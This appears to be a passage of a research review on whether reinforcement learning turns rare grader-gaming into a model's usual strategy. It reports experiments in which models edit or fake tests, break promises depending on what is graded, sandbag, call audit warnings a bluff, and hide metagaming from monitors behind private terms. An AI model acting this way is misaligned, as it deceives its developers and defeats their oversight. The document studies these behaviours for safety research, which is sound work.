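The gap between users and European law probably grew, but only a little. The growth in the grader's favour varied by task. It was clear on short Python tasks, with a probability of 1.000 for every rival. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probability was between 0.60 and 0.81. When the model had to answer an ethical dilemma alongside its code, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

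These probabilities account for the limited number of attempts but not for differences between training runs. Højmark and colleagues trained each copy only once. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates fell between 82% and 86%, which suggests that runs differ little, but the five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%. All the evidence of growth also comes from a single reinforcement learning run.

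#### The same knowledge, used more often

The late checkpoint also recalled the planted facts more often while it worked. In the ten sets with an ethical conflict, among the fifth of attempts with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned a planted preference rose from roughly 1% at the early checkpoint to 11% at the late one. Højmark and colleagues treat this as a possible confounder because they want to know whether the model became more inclined to side with the grader, not just more likely to remember the grader's preferences. They address it in the right-hand column of the table, but that evidence is weak for these ten sets because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts in any set recalled the facts correctly.

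However, the rise in recall is important for the dispute about integration. When the researchers asked directly about the grader's preferences, all four checkpoints answered almost perfectly. The checkpoints therefore had the same knowledge, but the later one used it in its work much more often. The researchers planted these facts after the o3 run, so no reward in that run could have depended on them. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened a general tendency to think about graders' preferences. The inertness argument's fourth premise, that rarely used self-knowledge will stay marginal throughout training, gives no reason to expect this.

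On the four sets of tasks where the researchers counted which party the model thought about, it almost always reasoned about the grader. It hardly ever mentioned what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, although it could usually recall this when asked. The model therefore often sided with the grader without considering the developers, rather than deliberately choosing against them. This makes the gap weaker evidence of disloyalty, but it is still equally good evidence that beliefs about graders affect behaviour.

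#### Other explanations

A later checkpoint might find it more believable that a grader cares about quotation marks than that a chief executive does. Højmark and colleagues asked an early and a late checkpoint to rate how realistic the documents were. The late one gave slightly lower ratings for all four parties, with no sign of a shift in the grader's favour. The researchers consider this weak evidence, since a model's stated rating may not reflect how deeply it absorbed the documents.

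Another possibility is that a model with more training in programming thinks harder about code, and that code brings a code grader to mind more naturally than European law. The researchers suggest comparing the grader with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they have not done so. Until someone does, this is probably the most serious alternative explanation.

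A skeptic could also cite a conflicting result from Højmark and colleagues, who tried a simpler version of the test that stated the preferences of the grader and its rival in the prompt. Both the early and the late checkpoint favoured the grader, but the late checkpoint's preference was no stronger, and in many comparisons it was weaker. The researchers argue that a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and reason about what the evaluator hopes to see. They also found that the late checkpoint was generally less responsive to instructions in the prompt, which would weaken its measured preference for an unrelated reason.

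Both explanations are reasonable. But the case for trusting the documents over the prompts rests partly on the documents producing the trend the researchers expected, and the researchers needed many attempts to find a recipe that worked reliably. Models whose training other researchers had controlled provide stronger support for their method.

### Models trained to hack

Redwood Research had trained two such models, based on gpt-oss-120b and on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It rewarded them for passing coding tests, without checking how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues used the same documents as before to measure the grader gap of each hacking model and of the model it was based on. The figures are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, in percentage points.

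| | Original model | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, average over three rivals | 33 | 86 |
| gpt-oss-120b, grader against users | 29 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5, average over three rivals | 2 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5, grader against users | 0 | 7 |

Each rate comes from about 1,000 attempts, so the sampling error on a single gap is at most about four points either way. The change in gpt-oss-120b is therefore far too large to be noise, while the change in Kimi's gap against users is modest. This agrees with Redwood Research's independent impression that gpt-oss-120b picked up hacking faster than Kimi and reasoned about reward more openly. The documents also suited Kimi less well, since OpenAI's grader and leadership have little relevance to a Chinese company's model.

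The documents did not mention editing test files, and the hacking did not reward list comprehensions. Learning only to edit tests would not explain why the model changed how it builds lists. At least in gpt-oss-120b, training on one way of exploiting a grader made the model much more responsive to an unrelated belief about what graders like. This is better evidence that reinforcement can strengthen a general use of beliefs about graders than Pangolin or the reward-model biases, because here the model found the exploit itself during reinforcement learning.

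The comparison is still not evidence about rare gaming, because Redwood Research set out to produce reward hackers, and it doesn't show how often either model tried to exploit the tests at the start.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues also planted beliefs about honesty, which matters more than a model's choice of quotation marks. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other was taught the reverse. Both then faced a programming task that required a restricted editing tool. To get the access they needed, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it to finish the task.

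| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so sampling error is at most about six points either way. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

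The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate of about 87% even before it had read any documents, so that figure doesn't show that the documents made it dishonest. But learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise on 91% of attempts. The late checkpoint could evidently be honest, but whether it was honest depended largely on what it thought would be graded. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original level, probably because both repeatedly mentioned honesty.

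In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking example, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader probably ran unit tests, which would fail if the model stopped to admit defeat, so it decided to make the promise and break it. The model combined a planted belief with its own guess about how the task was graded. A model has to make such guesses to game its training, but not to follow a planted preference for comprehensions.

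### From the grader gap to an integration rate

The correlations and averages in studies of stated values are almost no evidence of how often a model uses what it knows. The grader gap is more informative because it compares the same model under opposite beliefs. For the original gpt-oss-120b, before Redwood Research trained it to hack, the rates under the two beliefs differed by 33 percentage points, so at least 33% of attempts would have come out differently had the beliefs been reversed. Plain gradient ascent becomes very slow at starting rates of 0.1% or 0.01%, and 33% is 330 times the first and 3,300 times the second.

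This is a serious problem for any version of the inertness argument in which facts from documents have no effect on behaviour. But the integration rate, p, concerns gaming prompted by a model's own self-knowledge, and it could be much lower for several reasons.

The most important difference from ordinary training is repetition. Each copy read about 9,200 documents on what two parties prefer, with no other text mixed in. Højmark and colleagues also left out two steps that other researchers had added to the usual method to keep planted facts from intruding on unrelated topics. Even so, models seldom recalled the facts on some tasks. Ordinary training text covers the contents of one developer's hidden tests in far less concentrated form. But it discusses hidden tests and reward models in general from many angles, and GPT-3's results suggest that varied wording matters more than repetition.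 Planted beliefs may therefore be a fair guide to how models use common knowledge about grading, but a poor guide to how they use obscure details.

The documents also stated exactly what the grader would reward. On a real task the model would have to work this out, so a large gap gives no information about reliability, q. Acting on the belief was unusually easy too. Writing a comprehension instead of a loop takes no extra effort and doesn't stop the code from working, whereas a guess about hidden tests may take a lot of reasoning and fail. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers suspect that models recall planted facts less reliably in complex environments.

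A large gap also doesn't establish the model's motive, since a schemer and a model that values approval for its own sake would both write comprehensions. Researchers might be able to tell the two apart by planting the belief that a grader's scores no longer affect the model's training or future use. Only the model that values approval for its own sake would then still have a reason to please the grader. The result would be hard to interpret if the model doubted the documents, and a model capable of scheming might be especially likely to doubt them.

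Finally, these copies were not rewarded for pleasing the imaginary grader. The grader gap measures how a model uses a belief at one point in training, and comparing checkpoints shows that this use can increase. To test whether reinforcement can make a rare use common, researchers have to start from a known low rate, reward the behaviour when it occurs, and track its rate through training.

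## Experiments on whether reinforcement selects and keeps a minority strategy

To test whether reinforcement selects and keeps a minority strategy, researchers reward a strategy that a model uses on only some of its attempts and track how often the model uses it. In several experiments, reinforcement turned a strategy that the model initially used on around 5% of attempts into its usual one. When the starting rate is below 1%, the outcome varies with the length of the run, the model and the task. Most of the strategies are ways of solving problems or tampering with tests, so the experiments are better evidence about how reinforcement affects a rare strategy than about self-knowledge.

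### Choosing among strategies a model already has

Barzdukas and colleagues taught Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Each question had the label A or B. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. Every reply began with the character's name. The model learned to answer as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

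Alice's share rose to almost 100%. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to what the model had scored before it learned either character. Accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0, although the questions were the same. The reward depended only on the answer, so reinforcement made Alice's name and the refusals under label B more common because they belonged to the same strategy as the right answers. According to the occasional-integration reply, reasoning about the grader would spread in the same way.

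Accuracy rose by less than Alice's share because the researchers tested the model on its most likely answer, which exaggerates small imbalances between the characters. When they sampled answers at random in preliminary runs, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. Testing only the most likely answer could therefore miss a rare strategy.

Proposition 2.1, which Barzdukas and colleagues prove, describes this kind of selection. Suppose that a model follows one of several fixed strategies, and that the probability wᵢ of each depends on its own logit. Let rᵢ be the average reward that strategy i earns in training, and r* the highest of these averages. If the rewards are not all equal and the logits follow plain gradient ascent, two things happen:

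- **Concentration.** If rᵢ < r*, then wᵢ(t) → 0 as t → ∞. Any strategy that earns less than the best one eventually disappears.
- **Amplification.** If rᵢ = rⱼ = r* and wᵢ(0) > wⱼ(0), then wᵢ(t)/wⱼ(t) keeps increasing. When two strategies are equally good and the best available, the more common one pulls further ahead.

Under the proposition, reinforcement concentrates on the best strategy no matter how rare that strategy is at the start. But the proposition puts no limit on how long this takes, and it assumes that strategies never improve with practice. It also doesn't establish whether the less common of two equally good strategies dies out or keeps a small share.

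The experiment with Alice and Bob did not test rare strategies, since both characters began near 50%. Barzdukas and colleagues also ran two experiments with rarer strategies. One used twenty characters, which began at an average of 5% each. Each character answered questions under three of six labels and refused questions under the other three. The researchers rewarded correct answers under labels A, D and F. The only character that answered under all three rose to nearly 100%, even though nine others answered under two of them.

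In the other experiment, three characters answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively, and refused later ones. They made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples the model learned from. Training on questions dated 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 characters equally, and the more common 2025 character rose to 81%, as amplification predicts. Training on questions dated 2026 then raised the 2026 character to 96%. It had remained common enough during the earlier training to recover when only its answers were rewarded.

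#### When a rising rate is really routing

A strategy can become more common without replacing the others. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic. Some problems gave a number and asked for the result of a series of operations, while others gave the result and asked for the original number. The model could reason forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each method suited one kind of problem. They taught some copies of the model a single method. They taught other copies both, using each method on a random half of the examples. They then trained the copies with reinforcement learning on harder problems.

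| Methods the model had learned | Accuracy before reinforcement | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

Within about 40 training steps, the copies with both methods had learned which one to use on which problem. When half of the training problems suited forward reasoning, the model came to use it on about half of them, and when 90% did, on about 90%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that routing each problem to the best available strategy explains the apparent amplification of forward reasoning in the 90% case, where the overall rate alone would suggest that it was replacing the other method.

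If gaming follows this pattern, its overall rate should settle near the share of tasks on which it increases reward. The average could then look marginal, and so seem to support the fourth premise of the inertness argument, even if reinforcement had made gaming routine on some tasks.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical data and found that reinforcement consistently made one output pattern dominant. Models of different sizes settled on different patterns after training on the same data, so knowing what a model has learned is not enough to predict which pattern will dominate.

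The results in the table also support the skeptic in one way, because reinforcement selected and improved existing strategies but did not produce new ones. Copies that had learned only one method never discovered the other, and their accuracy on problems that required it barely changed.

### Reward hacking that starts near zero

The strategies in these experiments were harmless and fairly common. Reward hacking is closer to gaming, and it often starts out much rarer. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file and can also edit a second file that contains the test, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the test to accept anything.

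When researchers trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The researchers then took models that had not learned to hack and, before reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Because o4-mini occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and the researchers kept every solution that passed the test, about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. After training on these examples, the models still almost never hacked.

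Reinforcement then affected the models very differently. Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking on 96.3% of problems when it gave its most likely answer and on 85.0% when its answers were sampled at random. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero throughout. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero and the model eventually solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Fewer than 200 examples therefore determined whether this model learned to hack or to solve the problems honestly.

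Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a smaller set of 2,000 examples. These are the approximate rates at which hacking levelled off in three models.

| Share of hacks in the examples | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 19% | 40% |
| 10% or 20% | 80% | 45–52% | 45–52% |

For Llama, the share affected only how soon hacking took over, as the simple growth equations predict. For the two Qwen models, it also affected the final level of hacking, though longer runs might have closed the gap. The concentration of hacks seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B reached 80% after seeing 100 hacks among 2,000 examples, but stayed below 20% after seeing nearly twice as many among 15,600.

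#### Hacks that a model has only read about

The models in *Countdown-Code* had seen hacks performed, so they could have imitated them without knowing anything about graders. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents that described hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's production environments. The model discovered the hacks during these tasks, and training reinforced them. It also became misaligned in unrelated ways, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

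In a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models. They wrote about 70,000 documents describing three hacks, such as exiting a program with a success code before the tests can run. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned these hacks 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for models that were not. On coding tasks that gave no hint of a hack, the trained models used one at a rate the researchers call extremely small, and the original models never did.

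The two sides disagree about this situation, in which a model knows how to exploit a grader but hardly ever does so. Under reinforcement, hacking became common in two Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, in both runs of each model. It never became common in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models, including the two gpt-oss models, learned to hack under most of the training settings. All four also learned when they had both read the documents and received this prompt. The gpt-oss models therefore needed the information in the prompt to start learning to hack, even if they had already read it in the documents. That is good evidence for the inertness argument in these two models. Their contrast with the Olmo models may not reflect a basic difference in how the models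 use knowledge, because OpenAI had already fully trained the gpt-oss models, while the Olmo models had not yet had any training after pretraining. The researchers also had to adjust the algorithm to encourage exploration before the models that had only read about hacks learned to use them.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used no documents. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding tasks with exploitable graders, arranged to encourage exploration. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. On one group of tasks, the researchers had tried to prevent any single hack from always working, but gpt-oss-120b learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. The same model had failed to take up hacking in the institute's experiment. A model's starting rate of hacking evidently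 depends on the tasks as well as the model, so the fact that it rarely exploits one grader is weak evidence of what it will do with another.

#### From hacking to gaming

Hacking can become common without the model learning a general practice of gaming. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a varied set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained models hacked more often than the originals, but they often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up, or misjudged what the grader rewarded. In a maze task, a model could find the reward function by looking through the files and then exploit it. It rarely looked, though it succeeded the few times it did.

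This seems to conflict with the finding that hacking versions of the same two base models responded more strongly to planted beliefs about what graders like. The two results are compatible if training makes a model more likely to use a belief it already has about the grader, but not much more likely to look for one. Gaming a task such as the meeting-time function requires both, since the model has to think of the hidden tests and then guess their contents.

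Golechha and colleagues found that a model can hack without visibly reasoning about the grader. In several runs that penalised the model for moving away from its earlier policy, it wrote an honest attempt at the problem in its chain of thought and then submitted a hack. They suspect that it had memorised the hack. If so, the behaviour would be a habit rather than training gaming, even if it began with something the model had read.

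The evidence for wider misalignment is even weaker. In the open reproduction, the Olmo models that had learned to hack from documents behaved badly on an average of 5.7% to 12.8% of the misalignment tests, mostly because of one test that checked whether they would frame a colleague. Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no wider misalignment. Reinforcement of hacking is therefore poor evidence that training will produce a schemer's longer-term goals.

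### Whether the strategy lasts

In *Countdown-Code*, hacking lasted partly because some models gave up correct solutions they could already produce and hacked instead. Once a model stops attempting honest solutions, it can no longer improve at them enough to remove the advantage of hacking.

Instructions did little to stop a model from using a rewarded hack. Yudelson and Ivanov took a model that had learned to hack and trained it further under a prompt that forbade hacking in the strongest terms. Hacking declined briefly and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning.

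Changing the reward worked better. Khalifa and colleagues tried three penalties, which deducted between a quarter and three quarters of the reward whenever the model passed the test without solving the puzzle. All three reduced hacking to below 20% in Qwen2.5-7B, the most susceptible model, and honest performance recovered. Even with the largest deduction, a hack still earned more than an honest failure, but it now earned less than an honest solution. That was apparently enough to make the model return to solving puzzles.

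Hacking can also disappear during training and then return. In several long runs, Golechha and colleagues saw a model learn to hack, collapse until it earned almost no reward, and then learn to hack again more robustly, and they have no explanation for this pattern. Someone who examined only a checkpoint from during the collapse would probably conclude that the hacking had been temporary.

These results are about behaviour, but a schemer's goal also has to survive, possibly through long periods in which nothing rewards it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small networks that move through mazes and have no language. They trained each agent to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then trained copies to reach a different object, and offered each agent a choice between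 pairs of objects to see what it had come to value.

Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. An agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would learn to like crosses strongly and black things only a little. By analogy, a model that learned to care about reward early on might carry that motive into later training, which would reinforce it further and strengthen other motives less than it otherwise would.

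However, the early values did not reduce these agents' reward. In the runs that show the effect, the maze contained only one object during the second stage, so an agent that still preferred blue rings could not waste time on one. The result is therefore not evidence against the objection that a goal weakens if it lowers reward on ungamed rollouts.

### Experiments that vary the starting rate

None of the experiments described so far measures what happens as the starting rate falls by factors of ten. Three others come closer, and their results differ on how much rarity matters.

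The result most favourable to the reply comes from *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025). Models had to work out whether a list of 50 symbols contained an even or odd number of minus signs. A quarter of the training examples included step-by-step working, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to write out the working on about a quarter of attempts. They got the answer right when they did so and guessed otherwise. Reinforcement then quickly led them to write out the working on every attempt.

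The researchers proved a result for a simplified version in which the model repeatedly retrains on its own correct answers. Working is always right and guessing is right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of working. If p is its share in one round, the share in the next is

2p / (1 + p)

From a starting rate of 1%, working passes one third after six rounds and becomes the model's most likely response. From 0.01%, this takes thirteen rounds. Replicator dynamics predicts this mild dependence on rarity. But the proof allows more training steps per round when working is rarer, because the model has to see enough examples of it, so counting rounds leaves out some of the extra training that rarity requires.

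The same study shows that using a strategy frequently does not help if the model cannot carry it out correctly. When the researchers applied the method to multiplying seven-digit numbers and included step-by-step working in 10% of examples, the model never learned to do the working correctly, so reinforcement had no successful strategy to select. Similarly, reinforcement would have nothing to select in a model that often speculated about its grader but could not use the speculation to write passing code.

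*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from rewarding models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The models differ in size and generation, so the starting rate may not be the only reason. The failure also depended on an all-or-nothing reward. The paper reports that reinforcement can teach a behaviour that a model almost never produces at first if the model gets partial credit for coming close. Gaming might likewise develop in stages if a grader rewarded partial success.

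#### An experiment across three orders of magnitude

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, varied the starting rate directly. They trained very small language models from scratch on 9 million games in which a player has to get past obstacles. In most games, for example, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. By controlling the training games, the researchers made the switch to the hammer at that point as common as one decision in 23 or as rare as one in 23,000.

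They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning, totaling 102,400 attempts. At the highest starting rate, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch, but none of the 90 runs with starting rates of one in 232 or lower did. In those 90 runs, the probability of switching fell by between a quarter and a half.

The decline is a problem for the reply because the growth equations predict that a better strategy will become more common, however slowly. The prediction probably failed because the equations treat each decision separately. Trying the key again is right after one failure, but a network that learns this may also become more likely to try it again after two failures. Reasoning about graders could decline in the same way if it wastes effort on most tasks and helps on only a few.

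More training reversed the result, however. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch from a starting rate of one in 232. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict success from a number calculated before training, the expected count of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If the chance of this on a single attempt is s and a group contains N attempts, the group contributes

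1 − (1 − s)^N

Adding this up over every group gives the count. Runs had about a 10% chance of learning the switch when the count was about 10, a 50% chance at about 35, and a 90% chance at about 80. The same number of attempts worked better when split into many small groups than into a few large ones, because a second success in a group adds little. When the researchers changed the learning rate, the algorithm or the size of the model, the threshold moved, but the count still predicted which runs would succeed.

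They calculate that an even chance would take about four times the original number of attempts for a switch that occurs one time in 232, and about 40 times the original number for a switch ten times rarer. The amount of training needed would then grow roughly in proportion to rarity, as under plain gradient ascent, rather than with its logarithm. They did not run the rarer case, so the lowest rate from which they saw a strategy take over is about 0.4%.

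Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to change tools after repeated failure, not just to use a hammer on a chest. This supports the reply's assumption that a few successes can strengthen a general practice, although the nine obstacles all worked in the same way.

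#### The experiment still to be done

The threshold in the puzzle is probably lower than the threshold for gaming. The key never works on a changed lock, so a success with the hammer stands out. A good guess about the tests would stand out less on a task that honest work often passes. The models also only had to choose between two tools, whereas gaming involves writing several sentences of reasoning about a grader.

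An equivalent experiment on a language model that reasons about its grader is still missing. Such reasoning can arise without researchers deliberately training a model to do it. Carlsmith's commentary on a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues discusses the finding that a production model sometimes reasoned strategically about its own training. For the experiment, researchers could finetune copies of one model to guess the contents of hidden tests on 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of rollouts, with the same reliability in every copy, then give every copy the same reinforcement learning. Graders could reward a good guess on only half the tasks, to separate a general increase in gaming from routing.

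The low starting rates would be hard to set and to check. In *Countdown-Code*, 1.2% of the examples were hacks but the models almost never hacked afterwards, so researchers can't reliably set the starting rate by choosing the share of examples. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could read the probability of a switch directly from the network because each action was short. A chain of thought can refer to hidden tests in many ways, so researchers would have to estimate the rate by sampling. At a rate of 0.01%, they would need about 100,000 rollouts to find ten cases. They would also need many runs at each starting rate. If gaming takes over in one run in ten, there is about a 35% chance that it takes over in none of ten runs.

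## Evidence from the training runs of frontier models

Nobody has published such an experiment on a language model's reasoning about graders, but OpenAI and Anthropic have found this kind of reasoning in training runs they did not design to produce it. Some of their figures measure awareness, meaning a sign in the network or its output that the model has recognized a test or a grader. Others measure written reasoning about what the grader will reward, or the model's actions, but none is quite an integration rate.

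### Metagaming during the training of o3

The most detailed account comes from OpenAI, where Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied the o3 run before any safety training. They gave successive checkpoints alignment tests, in which the model has a chance to misbehave, and capability tests of hard engineering tasks.

On the alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that its alignment might be under test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The run included no alignment tasks, so the model did not learn this response by practising on similar tests. On the capability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general, which an automated monitor detected in the model's chain of thought, rose on both kinds of test. Earlier tests of the finished o3 had shown that its statements about being tested affected how often it misbehaved.

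The model's knowledge seems to have changed much less than its use of that knowledge. When the researchers asked checkpoints afterwards whether a transcript came from a test or from real use, later checkpoints were not significantly more accurate than earlier ones. The experiments with planted beliefs showed the same pattern in this run. Both results count against the inertness argument's fourth premise.

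The evidence is weaker for very low starting rates. The 2% is an average over situations that might make a model suspect a test, measured at an early checkpoint in the part of the run that OpenAI studied. The rate on ordinary tasks when reinforcement learning began could have been far lower or about the same. The run therefore shows that reasoning about tests can become ten times more common, but not that it can do so when it starts out in only one attempt in 10,000.

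Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify a log to hide values above a limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. What the model stood to lose mattered more. In another test, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, and it reasoned more and more about being evaluated during training. This reasoning did not increase in a mirror version, where a score below the threshold would block deployment, although the model was told in both versions that it was in an evaluation.

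The model also came to use its own terms, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", for oversight outside the story of the task. The researchers noticed this only after a lot of manual reading, and a search for words like "grader" would have missed some of the metagaming.

The model's behavior also changed somewhat. As its explicit reasoning about reward increased, it more often searched its environment for a grader that it assumed was there. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained to hack seldom did this.

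Other findings from the run support the skeptic's view. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across all the training environments. The researchers also found no sign that the model had adopted a generally misaligned character, even on some of the tests that had revealed wider misalignment in Anthropic's reward-hacking models.

The lack of a net change in misaligned actions on the safety-board test is weak reassurance, because in many alignment tests such actions either increased or stayed at a similarly high rate. The rarity of hacking supports the skeptic better, since it makes it unlikely that metagaming spread by finding hacks. But training gaming need not involve hacking, and metagaming could have grown because it helped the model satisfy its graders legitimately. It could also have contributed nothing to reward and grown only because it accompanied other reasoning that did. The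 published figures do not distinguish these explanations.

### After safety training

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before deploying it. The table compares the last capability checkpoint with the deployed model.

| Test | Metagaming (reasoning) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a coding task that is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | — |
| Answering questions when a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
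| Recording values that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Metagaming can evidently survive safety training. OpenAI suggests that a model could get through it by working out what each task rewards, without coming to care about the rules or the user. If the model guesses wrong, adjusting its guess may be easier than changing its reasons for acting. The apparent success in the log test could mean that the model learned to behave well for good reasons or that it learned to stop writing its metagaming down. The researchers were still trying to tell which.

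Further capability training can also bring back behaviour that safety training had removed. In a separate experiment, researchers trained OpenAI's o4-mini not to scheme by teaching it to reason from written rules. On the test where a high score blocks deployment, the resulting model sandbagged on 0 of 600 attempts before additional capability training and 14 of 600 after it. These figures count what the model did. Given the sample sizes, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.5% before the additional training and was probably between 1.4% and 3.9% after it, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

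The model did not cite the rules in any of the 14 attempts. In many of them, it reasoned about what the evaluation was for and how to satisfy its grader, and it often concluded that the developers wanted a low score. Across all attempts at this test, such reasoning became about 12 percentage points more common, a larger increase than the average over all the tests.

This result partly supports both sides. Capability training made the model reason about the grader more often and sometimes act on that reasoning, as the occasional-integration reply predicts. But the model apparently guessed wrong about what its developers wanted, which supports the skeptic's point about reliability. The researchers left the analysis out of their paper because they had not validated it thoroughly, and they doubt that reasoning about grading is the whole explanation.

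In ordinary use, metagaming is much rarer, at about 0.01% of Codex conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. These rates count only what the automated monitor caught in the models' reasoning, and they come from different models, so they shouldn't be compared. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed awareness that it was in deployment. The low rates don't clearly support the inertness argument, because most ordinary conversations contain no hint of a grader, and a model that used its self-knowledge only where it was relevant would also seldom metagame in them.

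### A reward hint that conflicts with the instructions

The alignment tests have elaborate stories, so a model might reason at length about one to work out whether the story is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test with no story. The prompt contains an instruction and a stray field that appears to describe the grading. The field suggests that an odd number will earn reward, but giving one violates the instruction. The researchers define the gaming rate as how often the model gives an odd number anyway, so the test measures the model's behavior.

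A late checkpoint from the o3 run followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the deployed o3 did, and it still did so when the researchers reworded the instructions. The model did not follow the hint when the field was labeled "cost" or "loss", but over the course of training it increasingly did when the label was "reward", "score" or "grade". It was therefore not just repeating a number that stood out in the prompt.

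The late checkpoint also followed the hint when the researchers encoded it in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, which the model decoded by reasoning alone. It still followed the hint on some attempts when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it to. It also followed the hint when an audit was nearly certain, and when warned that a person would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the instructions. In some of that reasoning, the model decided that the warning was a bluff.

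The hint reveals what earns reward, so the test does not measure how well the model can guess it. Part of the increase may also arise because the late checkpoint follows instructions less in general, which would make it follow a conflicting hint more often even if it were no more drawn to reward than before.

In the discussion under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a critic argues that a model that takes the test's bait probably wants reward on the current task, because a coherent schemer would avoid bait so obvious. A researcher who had studied o3's reasoning disagrees, noting that safety training had not yet started, so the model had little reason to expect a penalty for looking misaligned. The model also often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it or that its developers intended it to follow the hint. The researcher adds that a schemer that had learned to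 pursue reward out of habit might take the bait without considering its long-term goal.

The researcher concludes that nobody can currently tell which kind of gamer this model was, although it probably couldn't pursue a long-term goal coherently and in secret. That seems right. The test is good evidence that reward can outweigh instructions, but weak evidence about why this happens.

The two also disagree about why the deployed o3 has a lower gaming rate. The critic thinks safety training mostly removed the tendency for the right reasons. The researcher expects that o3 often resists the hint because it recognises a trap, since its chain of thought frequently mentions one. The researcher had not yet tested whether those thoughts are why it resists.

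### The dispute over DeepSeek R1 and o3

Roger's optimism about scheming rests partly on a different model, DeepSeek R1. In *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, Roger notes that scheming is absent even from the written reasoning of R1-Zero, a version whose training didn't push the reasoning to look harmless. R1 did learn the crude hack of giving a final answer when it had no idea what the answer was, but its reasoning never looked like an attempt to work out what the reward was and how to exploit it.

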